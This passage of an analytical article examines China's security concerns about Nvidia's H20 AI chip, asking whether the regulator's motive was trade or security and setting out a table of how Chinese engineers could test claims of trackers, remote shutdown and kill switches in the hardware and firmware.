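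China also had its own chip industry to protect, and some commentators thought strong demand for the H20 would hurt Huawei's competing Ascend chips. Wang argued that one Ascend model already had more computing power than the H20, and that Chinese companies bought the H20 only for its higher bandwidth and compatibility with Nvidia's software. A security warning could push Chinese companies toward Huawei without the government having to admit that it was restricting imports.

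But in July the regulator did less than it probably would have if it had planned to keep the H20 out. It asked for an explanation and documents, but did not announce a ban or a formal review like the one it had used against Micron two years earlier. The American proposals that the regulator cited were real, and restricting the H20 would also hurt Chinese AI companies that wanted it.

The most plausible explanation is that the security concern was genuine but its timing was political. Tracking how the concern changed over time would help test this. If it faded whenever trade talks went well, with no new technical information, trade was probably the main motive. If the regulator named the documents it needed and relaxed its position after getting them, security probably mattered more. Neither pattern would show whether the H20 has a backdoor, because a government's motive for making an accusation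 doesn't determine whether it is true.

### What China could have tested

China had large numbers of H20s to examine and could spare some to destroy, so it could have tested several of the claims without Nvidia's help.

| Claim about the H20 | What China could do alone | What it would need from Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| The board contains a tracker or other added part | X-ray boards and compare them with others of the same model | The authoritative parts list |
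| The chip or its software reports its location | Run servers on an isolated network and record everything they send | Source code, in case the function waits for a trigger |
| The chip needs outside permission to keep working | Run servers offline for months | Source code, in case the time limit is longer |
| The firmware contains a shutdown function | Disassemble any firmware that isn't encrypted | Decryption keys, source code and build tools |
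| The silicon contains a kill switch | Image the chip and reconstruct selected areas | Source code, the netlist and the layout file |

The tracking claim was the easiest to test, because a location check over the internet has to send a message out through the server. If ordinary H20 servers had been contacting Nvidia without their owners' knowledge, Chinese engineers could have recorded the traffic and published it.

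The remote-shutdown claim was much harder to test. Engineers could have shown that an H20 kept working offline for several months, and they could have looked for suspicious commands in readable firmware. They would have needed Nvidia's help to check any encrypted files.

China could also have compared the H20 with an H100 bought in another country. If the two chips use the same silicon, with some circuits disabled in the H20, a backdoor in that silicon would also be in H100s in American data centers. A function meant only for Chinese customers would therefore more likely be in the firmware, package or settings that distinguish the two models, so inspectors could have started there. They would have found many legitimate differences, though, because Nvidia had weakened the H20 on purpose.

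Imaging a complete H20 die would have cost little compared with an order of 300,000 chips, but evaluating the whole design would have required Nvidia's source code and layout file.

The regulator's request for "supporting materials" could have been useful if it had been specific. Chinese engineers would have learned far more from the firmware's decryption keys, its source code and a way to reproduce the shipped files than from another written denial. Nvidia would have had commercial reasons to refuse, and American export rules might have stopped it from agreeing. Even with these materials, the engineers would have had to examine the next update too, especially if Congress had changed the law in the meantime.
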